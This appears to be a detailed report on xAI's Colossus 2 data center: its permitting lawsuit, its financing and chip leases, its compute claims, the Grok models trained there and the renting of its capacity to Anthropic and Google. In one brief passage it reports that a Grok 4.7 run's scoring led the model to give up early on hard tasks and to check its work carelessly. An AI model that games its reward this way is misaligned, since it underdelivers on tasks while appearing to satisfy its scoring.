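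The ruling leaves xAI in a weak position on the central question. The company doesn't claim to have had permits for the temporary turbines, and the judge has rejected its main reason for not needing them. The state's letter could still help xAI argue for lower penalties, since courts consider whether a violator tried in good faith to comply. They also consider how much the violator gained by not complying, which would count against xAI.

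### What xAI stands to lose

The daily penalty is small for a company of this size. Between the first turbine's arrival and 5 December 2026 there were 491 days, so the maximum for one continuous violation would be

491 × $124,426 = about $61 million.

The complaint has three claims. If the court treated each as a separate violation for the whole period, the maximum penalty would be about $183 million, or roughly four and a half days of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX. The maximum would be much higher if the court counted every turbine separately, but judges often impose less than the maximum.

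An order to stop the turbines would cost xAI far more. In June it could have shut down most of Colossus 2. Since late November, the grid may have been able to supply a little over half of the site's peak demand. That weakens the argument that an injunction would shut down Grok, although xAI would still have to idle many of its chips unless enough permanent turbines were ready.

By early December, Brown did not appear to have ruled on the injunction the NAACP requested in May. If the temporary turbines are gone by July 2027 as agreed, an order to shut them down could become pointless, much as the Memphis appeal did. The claim for penalties would normally continue, because it concerns the months when the turbines were running.

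## How Colossus 2 was paid for, and the claim of one million GPUs

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had cost about $35.8 billion by mid-June 2026. xAI earned far too little to pay for it, so the company sold shares, borrowed at 12.5% interest and leased chips from an investment firm whose founder sits on SpaceX's board. SpaceX then bought xAI, refinanced its loans and sold shares of its own.

xAI also claimed that its Colossus sites had ended 2025 with the equivalent of more than a million H100s. By the usual measure they reached that number a few months later, and they had fewer than half a million actual GPUs.

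### The January 2026 funding round

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis asked whether xAI could afford Colossus 2. It expected the site to cost tens of billions of dollars, and thought most of xAI's revenue was transfers from X, which Musk also controlled. It suggested that Musk could turn to Persian Gulf investors, get Tesla to invest more, or borrow against his own shares. It had also heard talk of a funding round of up to $40 billion.

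On 6 January 2026, eleven days before Musk's gigawatt post, xAI (2026) announced that it had raised $20 billion, exceeding its $15 billion target. The investors included Valor Equity Partners, StepStone, Fidelity, Baron Capital and two Gulf funds, the Qatar Investment Authority and MGX. Nvidia and Cisco also invested. Nvidia is xAI's main chip supplier, so some of its investment probably came back as GPU orders.

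xAI said it would use the money to build data centers faster, develop and release AI products, and pay for research. It didn't say how much would go to each.

SpaceX's registration statement has more detail. Investors paid $75.46 a share, about twice the $36.56 of the previous round. xAI had authorized 265 million shares for the round, so the full amount was

265 million × $75.46 = $20.0 billion.

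By 31 December xAI had sold 179 million of the shares for $13.5 billion, about two-thirds of the total. Tesla agreed in January to buy $2 billion of the same shares, but it is unclear whether the announced $20 billion included that purchase.

Earlier rounds had brought in about $18 billion from outside investors. SpaceX had also invested well before it bought the company, and held about 55 million shares from the previous round, worth $2 billion at that round's price.

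### A million H100-equivalents

In its January announcement, xAI said its computers at "Colossus I and II" ended the year "with over one million H100 GPU equivalents," which is a measure of computing speed. It had far fewer physical GPUs, with about 230,000 at Colossus 1 and either 110,000 or 220,000 at Colossus 2, depending on whether xAI had installed the second cluster there by then.

Colossus 1 had about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so it counts as one. A GB200 counts as about 2.5. That gives

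150,000 + 50,000 + (30,000 × 2.5) = 275,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had 278,000 in mid-January 2026. Colossus 1 brings the total to 553,000, a little over half the million xAI claimed. Adding Colossus 1 to Epoch AI's later estimates gives 831,000 in early April and 1,387,000 in mid-June, so by this count the two sites passed a million between those dates.

xAI may have meant every GPU it had installed, including those not yet running. SpaceX's nameplate compute draw of 0.8 gigawatts at the end of 2025 converts to roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents if the measure is IT power, or 920,000 if it is GPU server power. SpaceX rounds to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, so the true number could have been just under a million. By the end of March 2026, when the draw was 1.0 gigawatt, the same conversion gives about 1.0 to 1.2 million. xAI's claim was therefore probably premature,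 but by no more than about three months if installed chips count.

xAI did not explain how it converted its chips, and a more generous conversion could have produced the number. By Nvidia's projection for training large models, for example, each GB200 would count as four H100s. Companies also sometimes quote the speed of newer chips on 4-bit numbers, which is at least double their 8-bit speed, and compare it with the H100's 8-bit speed.

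| What counts at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Colossus 1 and the first cluster at Colossus 2 | 553,000 |
| The same, plus the second cluster | 831,000 |
| All GPUs implied by SpaceX's 0.8 gigawatts | 800,000 to 920,000 |
| Colossus 1 and both clusters, with each GB200 or GB300 counted as four H100s | 1,200,000 |
| Colossus 1 and both clusters, using 4-bit speed for the GB200s and GB300s | about 1,700,000 |

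The two highest counts both need the second cluster. Without it, the total is 760,000 using Nvidia's projection and about 900,000 using 4-bit speeds.

SpaceX's power figures rule out another way of reaching a higher total, which is to treat each GB200 as a two-GPU module. The figures allow 1.9 kilowatts for each GB200 in the first cluster, but two GPUs at full power would need 2.4 kilowatts, even without the rest of the server.

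The announcement attributes the million GPUs to Colossus 1 and 2, so chips rented in other companies' data centers shouldn't count toward the total. If they were included, they could make up the difference, since SpaceX lists higher cloud computing costs among the reasons for the AI business's losses in 2025.

The most likely explanation is that xAI counted the second cluster, whether or not it was running, and used a more favorable conversion than Epoch AI's.

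### The chip leases from Valor

Valor Equity Partners, the first investor named in the January announcement, has also financed xAI's chips. Its founder, Antonio Gracias, is a SpaceX director and a close friend of Musk's. *Elon Musk’s best friend could make more than $100 billion* (Roytburg, 2026) describes three leases that Valor signed with an xAI subsidiary called CTC in October 2025, January 2026 and April 2026.

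The arrangement is a sale and leaseback. CTC sells GPUs to Valor, which gives xAI a large sum of cash at once. CTC then rents the same GPUs and goes on using them. SpaceX gives the total payments due under the three leases:

$6,986 million + $6,633 million + $6,587 million = $20.2 billion.

xAI had paid $2.8 billion of this by the end of April 2026, which left $17.4 billion. SpaceX does not say which data center the equipment is in. The dates suggest Colossus 2, because CTC signed the first lease a week before the satellite image from which Epoch AI dates the first cluster, and the third about two months before the next expansion was running.

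Valor bought the GPUs, but SpaceX keeps them on its own books and records Valor's money as debt. This is because SpaceX classifies the first two deals as "failed" sale-leasebacks, which don't count as sales for accounting purposes. Under US rules, a sale-leaseback fails when, for example, the seller rents the equipment back for most of its useful life or agrees to pay nearly all of its value. At the end of March, SpaceX owed Valor $9.0 billion under the first two leases.

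In effect, Valor is a lender and the GPUs are its collateral. For the second lease, SpaceX recorded $5.4 billion of debt and will pay $6.6 billion, about 24% more than it borrowed.

SpaceX bears most of the risk that the GPUs will lose value. If a new generation of chips halved the GPUs' price next year, CTC would still owe the same payments. Valor would lose money if CTC and its guarantor stopped paying, because it would then have to recover what it could from used chips. It might also lose money if it gets the chips back at the end of a lease and they are worth less than it expected.

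Roytburg writes that SpaceX guarantees the payments, and takes this as a sign that xAI could not have borrowed on such terms by itself. SpaceX says only that the guarantor is SpaceX "or one of its subsidiaries." At the end of 2025, before the merger, xAI's main operating company was guaranteeing part of the first lease. Which company is the guarantor matters less now that SpaceX owns all of xAI, since SpaceX could hardly let xAI default without damaging its own credit.

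Roytburg also suggests that the deals would have kept the financing off SpaceX's balance sheet if its auditor, PwC, had accepted them as ordinary leases. That is only partly right, because ordinary long-term leases also appear on the balance sheet, but as lease liabilities instead of debt.

Nell Minow, a corporate governance specialist, told Roytburg that the deals were "deeply troubling." Robert Willens, who teaches accounting and tax at Columbia Business School, was also worried. He noted that SpaceX describes some of its dealings with Tesla as being on terms "no less favorable" than an unrelated party would offer, but makes no such promise about Valor. He said that if xAI is overpaying, the excess is a "disguised dividend" for Gracias.

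The missing sentence is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that xAI overpaid. Judging whether 24% is too much would require knowing the lease's length. xAI was already paying 12.5% a year on its bonds, so an unrelated lender would probably have charged a high rate too.

### What xAI spent and lost

SpaceX reports xAI's business, including X, as its AI segment. The table shows how quickly spending grew.

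| Period | Capital spending on AI | Share of SpaceX's capital spending | AI operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.5 billion | 10% | $4.0 billion |
| 2024 | $5.6 billion | 50% | $1.6 billion |
| 2025 | $12.7 billion | 61% | $6.4 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $7.7 billion | 76% | $2.5 billion |

The large loss in 2023 came mostly from a $3.8 billion write-down of the Twitter brand after Musk renamed the service X, and had little to do with data centers.

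The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* calls AI SpaceX's biggest cost driver by far. Adding capital spending to losses would count some costs twice, however. When xAI buys a GPU, the purchase counts as capital spending, and its cost then reduces profits as depreciation over the years the chip is in use.

Depreciation accounted for $3.6 billion of the AI segment's loss in 2025. Excluding depreciation, share-based pay and restructuring costs, the loss was $1.2 billion. Depreciation will rise as more of Colossus 2 comes into use. Spreading Epoch AI's figure of $35.8 billion evenly over five years would add $7.2 billion a year, twice the segment's depreciation in 2025. The true figure should be somewhat lower because buildings last longer than chips.

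The AI segment's capital spending from the start of 2025 to March 2026 was $20.5 billion, close to Epoch AI's estimate of $18.6 billion for Colossus 2 in early April. The match may be partly luck, because xAI was also expanding Colossus 1 during that time and capital spending leaves out some equipment. SpaceX's balance sheet shows that its property and equipment grew by $21.5 billion in 2025, more than its capital spending of $20.7 billion, even though depreciation should have reduced the increase. Some equipment must therefore have been added without being counted as capital spending. It may have included chips that Valor paid for directly and purchases that SpaceX had not yet paid for.

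xAI kept its initial spending on power low by renting. SpaceX reports that in April 2025 xAI put $86 million into its turbine joint venture with Solaris. In March 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy $805 million of additional turbines, with payments running through 2029.

xAI bought $191 million of Tesla's Megapack batteries in 2024, $506 million in 2025 and $269 million in April 2026. The total, $966 million, is nearly half of the $2 billion that Tesla invested in xAI.

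### The cost per megawatt

The $2.7 million per megawatt that SpaceX deleted from its draft filing is hard to square with what the whole site cost. Epoch AI's estimate for June 2026 works out to

$35.8 billion ÷ 946 MW = $37.8 million per megawatt,

which is 14 times as much. The two figures are compatible if SpaceX left out the chips.

The benchmark that SpaceX used supports this. If $2.7 million was about a quarter of the benchmark, the benchmark was about $10.8 million. The *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* from JLL, a commercial real estate firm, puts the average construction cost in 2025 at $10.7 million per megawatt, and SpaceX lists a JLL outlook with almost the same title among its sources. JLL's average covers only the "shell and core", the data center before the tenant's computing equipment goes in. Fitting it out for AI can cost another $25 million per megawatt, which would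 bring the total to $35.7 million, close to Epoch AI's figure.

SpaceX's debt to Valor provides another check. The first two clusters have 430 megawatts of compute power, so at $2.7 million per megawatt they would have cost

430 MW × $2.7 million = $1.16 billion,

or about $5,300 per GPU. In March 2026 SpaceX owed Valor almost eight times that much for computing equipment. If the leases cover Colossus 2, the $2.7 million cannot include the GPUs.

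It may leave out some of the power equipment too. The Megapacks xAI bought in 2025 alone would come to $1.2 million per megawatt, nearly half of the claimed cost, although some of them may have gone to Colossus 1. Rented turbines wouldn't normally count as construction costs.

A low construction cost is still believable. The Whitehaven warehouse cost only about $0.2 million per megawatt for the first two clusters. If xAI built Colossus 2 for $2.7 million per megawatt instead of $10.7 million, it saved about $7.6 billion on 946 megawatts. That would be a real advantage over its rivals, but it is only about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate of the site's cost. Most of the money goes on chips, whose price doesn't depend on the cost of construction.

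Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. At that rate, SpaceX would need about 15 months to recover the $18.6 billion that Epoch AI estimates the first two clusters cost, before paying for electricity or staff. Morningstar argues that SpaceX could recover its AI infrastructure spending in less than a month, but that calculation leaves out the chips.

### What SpaceX's purchase and share sale changed

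Before the merger, xAI had to pay high interest rates to borrow. In June 2025 it borrowed $5 billion, most of it at a fixed rate of 12.5%. The merger made SpaceX responsible for this debt and for another $12.5 billion owed by X, much of it left over from Musk's purchase of Twitter. According to SpaceX, taking on so much debt put it in technical default on a credit line it wasn't using. Its banks waived the default a month later.

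In March 2026 SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to last until a company raises longer-term money. It used most of this to repay the debts of xAI and X. The new loan's interest rate was 4.58% at the end of March, compared with about 10% to 12.5% on the old loans. That saves roughly $1.1 billion a year, though SpaceX had to pay almost $1.2 billion in penalties for repaying early.

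The merger also gave xAI access to money from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The segment that includes Starlink had an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, less than the AI segment's operating loss. SpaceX as a whole generated $6.8 billion of cash from operations that year, about half of what it spent on AI equipment and buildings.

xAI's recent investors did well out of the deal. SpaceX valued xAI's shares at $75.46, the same price as in the funding round, and paid for them mostly in its own shares. At the $135 expected in SpaceX's public sale, an investor who had paid $75.46 would have held about $97 of SpaceX stock, a gain of 28% in roughly half a year.

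The $75 billion from the June share sale changed SpaceX's finances far more. It was about twice Epoch AI's estimate of Colossus 2's total cost at the time. The bridge loan's terms required SpaceX to repay it from the proceeds within six months, which would leave about $55 billion before fees. In August, Epoch AI expected the site's total cost to reach $58 billion once the third building was finished, $22 billion more than in June. SpaceX could pay for that increase from the share sale alone.

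The remaining $55 billion would cover only between a ninth and a fifth of the $300 to $500 billion that SemiAnalysis estimated for Musk's larger plans in 2027. SpaceX told investors that it planned to fund growth with both debt and new shares, and that it could cut back on data centers if it needed fewer of them. If it did, it would still owe Valor for the chips it already has.

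## The Grok models trained on Colossus 2

Grok 4.5, which xAI released on 8 July 2026, is the first Grok model with good evidence of training at Colossus 2. Its successors came close to the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI over the summer but did not overtake them. Grok 5, the much larger model that SpaceX told investors it was training at the site, had not come out by early December 2026, although Musk had first promised it by the end of 2025.

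### Which models xAI trained there

On 8 April 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2 had seven models in training, adding, "Some catching up to do." Band Protocol's *Elon Musk SpaceXAI Colossus 2* reproduces his list. One was Imagine V2, from xAI's line of image and video generators. The other six were apparently versions of Grok: two with 1 trillion parameters, two with 1.5 trillion, one with 6 trillion and one with 10 trillion.

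Grok 4.5 almost certainly came from one of the 1.5-trillion-parameter models. According to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), Musk said in June that xAI had built it on V9, a model of that size and three times as large as the one then in use on X. V9 had finished training by late May. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) says the model's pretraining data runs up to January 2026, so at least the last part of training took place between January and May.

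The model card describes the training data and methods but not the hardware. The type of chip, however, suggests that the training took place at Colossus 2. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reports that xAI trained the model on tens of thousands of GB300s. SpaceX's registration statement lists 110,000 GB300s at Colossus 2, while Colossus 1 has only older chips. xAI could have rented GB300s from another company, but it had little reason to.

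Cursor, the coding-software company that SpaceX later bought, also linked a model to Colossus 2. It had been short of computing power and announced in the spring that it would train its models on xAI's Colossus machines. PulseAugur's *Completely New Cursor Model with SpaceX Coming Soon* reports a later Cursor announcement that linked a joint model with xAI to Colossus 2. That model was either Grok 4.5 or the base of Grok 4.7, since the two companies trained both together.

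The evidence that the later Grok releases were trained on Colossus 2 is indirect. xAI made Grok 4.6 by fine-tuning Grok 4.5, according to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes "a new, larger base model." Musk wrote that Grok 4.8 has 2.5 trillion parameters, in a post reported in September by IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). None of these sources gives the training location. But Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all of Colossus 1, which left Colossus 2 as the only large site where xAI could train.

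| Model | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence for Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | Model card dated 7 April | None known |
| Grok 4.5 | Released 8 July | Chip type, Musk's April list |
| Grok 4.6 | Released 12 August | Made from Grok 4.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | Released 21 September | Indirect, because Anthropic had rented Colossus 1 |
| Grok 4.8 | In beta testing | Indirect, for the same reason |
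| Grok 5 | Unreleased | SpaceX's registration statement |

### Grok 5 and its release dates

In August 2025 Musk said xAI would release Grok 5 by the end of that year. He thought the model had "a shot at being true AGI," according to R&D World. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese technology article, reports that at an investment conference that November he promised 6 trillion parameters, twice the size of the model behind Grok 3 and Grok 4, and put the chance of AGI at about 10%. By then he had moved the release to the first quarter of 2026.

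By April, two models were large enough to be Grok 5, but Musk didn't say which would get the name. In May, SpaceX said in its registration statement that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. The filing is much better evidence than a post on X, but it doesn't show how many of the site's GPUs were used.

In August, Grok 5 was due before the end of 2026, after Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7, according to the software vendor CometAPI. On 10 November, when a user asked whether Grok 4.8 could beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Musk said no and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. He thought Grok 5 should surpass it, perhaps in two or three months. That suggests a release in January or February 2027, more than a year after the original date.

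A shortage of chips may explain why xAI missed the 2025 date, since the first cluster at Colossus 2 didn't start until that October. It probably doesn't explain why xAI also missed the first quarter of 2026. A 90-day training run on the first cluster, starting on 19 October 2025, would have ended on 17 January 2026, the day Musk announced Colossus 2. That would have left about ten weeks for the rest of the work before the end of March. R&D World relayed a rumor that xAI would use more than 200,000 GPUs. The site may not have had that many running until April, but the first cluster was large enough to train a very big model.

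Software is a more likely cause. According to 新智元, Musk said in December that xAI had spent six to eight months rewriting its software for training and running models from scratch in C and C++, with help from engineers who had worked on SpaceX's satellites and rockets. Grok 4.8 is the first model he has linked to the new software. The plans for Grok 5 also grew. In August he said its training data would include everything SpaceX had produced in 25 years, because he wanted it to be the world's best AI engineer.

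In June, Musk promised a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. By early December, xAI appeared to have released only two, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7.

### How much computing a training run takes

The total number of arithmetic operations in a training run is

operations = number of GPUs × peak speed × utilization × time.

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the GPUs achieve on average. For the first cluster at Colossus 2, running for 90 days at 35% utilization, this gives

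110,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵ per second) × 0.35 × (7.78 × 10⁶ seconds) = 7.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

The peak speed here is for 16-bit numbers. Training with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI thinks most leading developers now do, would double the result if utilization stayed the same, but utilization tends to fall because faster arithmetic leaves the chips waiting longer for data. The 35% utilization used here is slightly lower than the 38 to 43% that Meta achieved with Llama 3.

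The table applies the same assumptions to other groups of chips. xAI trained Grok 2 on about 15,000 H100s, as Fortune reported in 2024, though not necessarily for 90 days.

| GPUs running for 90 days at 35% utilization | Operations |
|---|---|
| 15,000 H100s (Grok 2) | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 100,000 H100s (Colossus 1 when it opened) | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 110,000 GB200s (first cluster at Colossus 2) | 7.5 × 10²⁶ |
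| 220,000 GB200s and GB300s (first two clusters) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 440,000 GB200s and GB300s (the plan for mid-2026) | 3.0 × 10²⁷ |

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, so the first cluster could do one and a half times as much in three months. It also estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for its largest Llama 3 model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't normally disclose these figures for their newest models, so outsiders can't tell whether Grok 5 will have used more computing than its rivals.

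The operations a model needs can also be estimated from its size. Pretraining takes roughly

operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. Grok 4.5 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, which means that each token passes through only some of its parameters. Those are the active ones. xAI hasn't said how many there are, but a tenth is a reasonable guess, which would be 150 billion. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens. With 30 trillion, pretraining would take

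6 × (1.5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations,

or about three days on the whole first cluster.

If the 10-trillion-parameter model had a trillion active parameters and trained on 100 trillion tokens, it would need 6 × 10²⁶ operations, or 72 days on the same cluster. Both estimates could easily be off by a factor of several, but they suggest that xAI didn't need a gigawatt to pretrain Grok 4.5, and that it could pretrain even its largest announced model on a quarter of the GPUs planned for mid-2026. The rest of the site lets xAI train several models at once, finish sooner, or use more compute for post-training.

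### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

A model learns to predict text in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, many times. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software then adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into producing the attempts, which is the same work as answering a user. Each copy of the model can do this by itself on a rack or two. It sends back its text and the score, and every so often it receives updated parameters. For a 1.5-trillion-parameter model, the parameters take up 3 terabytes at two bytes each. Sending them to another building every ten minutes requires

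3 TB ÷ 600 s = 5 gigabytes a second,

or 40 gigabits, a tenth of what one of the network cards at Colossus 1 can carry. Pretraining copies of a similar model have to exchange a comparable amount after every step, and a step may last only seconds. Only the GPUs that adjust the parameters need such tight links during reinforcement learning, so a company could do much of the work on scattered or older machines.

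Long tasks create a different problem because some attempts take minutes and others take hours, so a system that waits for the slowest leaves most of its GPUs idle. One solution is to let copies of the model start new attempts with slightly outdated parameters, but the model then learns partly from attempts made by older versions of itself.

xAI has moved heavily toward reinforcement learning. It used the 200,000-GPU Colossus 1 for this stage of Grok 4, and improved the efficiency of the computing sixfold, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding*. TBPN Digest (2025) reported that Grok 4's computing was split equally between pretraining and the later stages.

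*Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that training compute increased more than tenfold over the previous version. If that figure covers all of the training, it is hard to reconcile with the reported equal split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. If Grok 4 started from the same pretrained model as Grok 3, an equal split would only about double the total. The tenfold increase may refer to reinforcement learning alone.

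xAI has described the training stages for its 2026 models but not how it divided the computing among them. After pretraining Grok 4.5, it trained the model on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data, including records of programmers working with AI agents, and then used reinforcement learning on office and software tasks. Many of those tasks had to be hard enough that even the leading models failed them, because a model learns nothing from a task it always solves. Cursor used groups of AI agents to build and test the training environments. For Grok 4.7, the two companies ran reinforcement learning for longer and favored problems that take many hours.

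Musk had planned to release Grok 4.7 on 12 September but postponed it. IT之家 reports that the likely reason was that the scoring in that run penalized long answers too heavily, so the model learned to give up early on hard tasks and to check its work carelessly.

If reinforcement learning keeps taking a larger share of the computing, the "coherent" cluster that SpaceX advertises will matter less, because reinforcement learning on office tasks mostly needs a lot of GPUs, wherever they are. Pretraining a 10-trillion-parameter model still benefits from having all its GPUs on one fast network.

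### How Grok compared with its rivals

Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost," in a post quoted by Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Opus is an Anthropic model line. Musk's claim was fair. Quartz (2026) noted that the model didn't outperform the largest and newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but xAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8.

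On 12 August 2026, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* quoted scores from an index that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, compiles from nine tests. By that measure, xAI had nearly caught up with its rivals. Grok 4.6 scored 61, up from 56 for Grok 4.5, while Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 62 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61.

The announcement, however, left out Anthropic's Opus 5, the strongest rival on many of the tests. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes Opus 5, which beat Grok 4.6 on ten of the card's 16 tests of coding, office work and engineering. Grok 4.6 did best on legal work and some kinds of computer-aided design. It also won CursorBench, a coding test, but Cursor had admitted that an old copy of its code accidentally got into Grok 4.5's training data and gave that model an advantage. Grok 4.6 started from Grok 4.5, so it may have kept some of that advantage.

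Outside companies ran most of these tests, which makes the scores more trustworthy than a developer's own, but the setup can still greatly affect the results. In July, xAI reported that Grok 4.5 had solved 29% of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming projects. That was more than any other model tested, with Opus 4.8 at 26%. In August, on a new version of the test, Grok 4.5 again scored 29% but came last of the eight models listed, while Opus 4.8, using Anthropic's own tools, scored 49%.

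The next table has results from the launch of Grok 4.7 on 21 September.

| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (software) | 40.4% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software) | 65.2% | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 20.3% | 37.6% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| AA-Briefcase 1.1 (office projects) | 1,546 | 1,657 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
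| EEBench (electronics) | 53.0% | 64.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 15.8% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| HealthBench Professional (medicine) | 48.5% | 56.7% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Grok 4.7 led on two of the seven, electronics and law. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra then beat Grok 4.7 on electronics. On GDPval, a broad test of office work, Grok 4.7 scored 1,695, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 1,542 but behind Fable 5.1's 1,735.

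The table overstates Grok 4.7's improvement over Grok 4.6 because xAI let the newer model think longer before answering in every row except DeepSWE. Grok 4.6 had scored 60% on EEBench in August at the same setting as Grok 4.7, so the gain there was about 4 points rather than the 11 in the table.

Musk admitted in November that Grok 4.8 was worse than Opus 5.5. That is probably the best summary of where xAI stood at the end of the year, because he had a strong incentive to say the opposite.

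### How much the extra computing helped

Grok improved a great deal in the months after Colossus 2 opened. On the version of GDPval in xAI's August model card, Grok 4.3 scored 1,085 and Grok 4.5 scored 1,526. These are Elo ratings, so the 441-point gap means graders should prefer Grok 4.5's work about 93% of the time.

The new data center and Cursor both contributed to the model's performance. xAI changed the model's size, data and practice tasks at once, and it has published no experiment that separates their effects. Cursor says that each increase in computing gave it a noticeably better model, but it also changed its methods along the way, for example by adding more pretraining to its second Composer model.

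For Grok 4.6, xAI kept the same pretrained model and improved the post-training. That alone brought a big improvement, raising the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index by 5 points and its DeepSWE score from 54% to 66%. Grok 4.7, which had a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning, gained about 6 more points on DeepSWE. This smaller gain doesn't prove that the larger base was worth less, because scores become harder to raise as they get higher.

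xAI's 2026 releases weren't especially big in any case. By Musk's figures, the model behind Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 4.5 and more than Grok 4.8. Smaller models are cheaper to run, which helps explain Grok's low prices. But it means that the public has yet to see a model that needed a site as large as Colossus 2. Grok 5 should be the first real test of whether the extra computing pays off.

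xAI also lost many of its best people. Musk founded the company with 11 researchers, and all of them had left by the end of March 2026, while V9 was probably still in training. In April, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some xAI staff wrote code with Anthropic's Claude instead of Grok. Buying Cursor brought in new researchers along with the data. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues thought an unusual method of reinforcement learning might let xAI overtake OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Fourteen months later, Musk still conceded that Anthropic was ahead.

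In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had "partly" used distillation from OpenAI's models to develop Grok. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which can transfer skills with a small fraction of the computing it took to develop them. Musk argued that AI companies generally do this to one another. He testified before xAI had finished V9, so his admission applies most directly to earlier versions. Cursor's data could have had a similar effect on Grok 4.5, because programmers also use OpenAI's models in Cursor, and the records of their work may contain those models' answers. To the extent that Grok learned from OpenAI's models, its scores reflect OpenAI's computing as well as xAI's.

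## Renting Colossus to Anthropic and other companies

xAI built the Colossus clusters to train Grok, but since May 2026 SpaceX has rented much of them to Grok's competitors. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month and Google pays $920 million. By early December, outside customers probably had all of Colossus 1 and somewhere between 40% and 62% of the GPUs at Colossus 2.

### How Anthropic became a tenant

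In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was short of computing capacity. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and it had been rationing access to its Claude models. Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" earlier that year, but after spending time with the company's staff, he wrote that nobody had set off his "evil detector." He said he was then willing to lease Colossus 1 to Anthropic because xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

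Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, which it said was more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 GPUs. The same day, it doubled the five-hour usage limits for subscribers to Claude Code, its programming tool, and raised the limits for developers who use its Opus models.

Colossus 1 is suited to running models that answer users' questions. Its mix of H100s, H200s and GB200s does little harm to this work, but it would slow down a single large training job.

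SpaceX's registration statement shows that the deal also covers Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while capacity grew, SpaceX says in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. If neither does, the payments will total nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Tom Brown, the Anthropic co-founder who runs its computing, wrote on X that the company would add GB200s at Colossus 2 throughout June. Anthropic would use them mainly to run Claude for subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

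Fortune (2026) puts Anthropic's share at roughly 325,000 GPUs across both sites. Colossus 1 accounts for 220,000 to 230,000 of them, which leaves about 100,000 at Colossus 2. SpaceX lists only 110,000 GB200s there, all in the first cluster. If Fortune's number is right, Anthropic now uses most of the cluster that was running when Musk announced Colossus 2 in January.

### Google, Reflection AI and Cursor

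Google signed next. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports that Google will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029. Google could cancel if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by 30 September. After 31 December 2026, either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to Constellation Research.

Google is an unexpected customer because it designs its own AI chips and runs some of the world's largest data centers. It called the deal a "short-term" way to get "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents, after demand exceeded its expectations. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Google Are Paying SpaceX $2.17 Billion Every Month* reports that statement and adds that Google was an early investor in SpaceX and has an executive on SpaceX's board.

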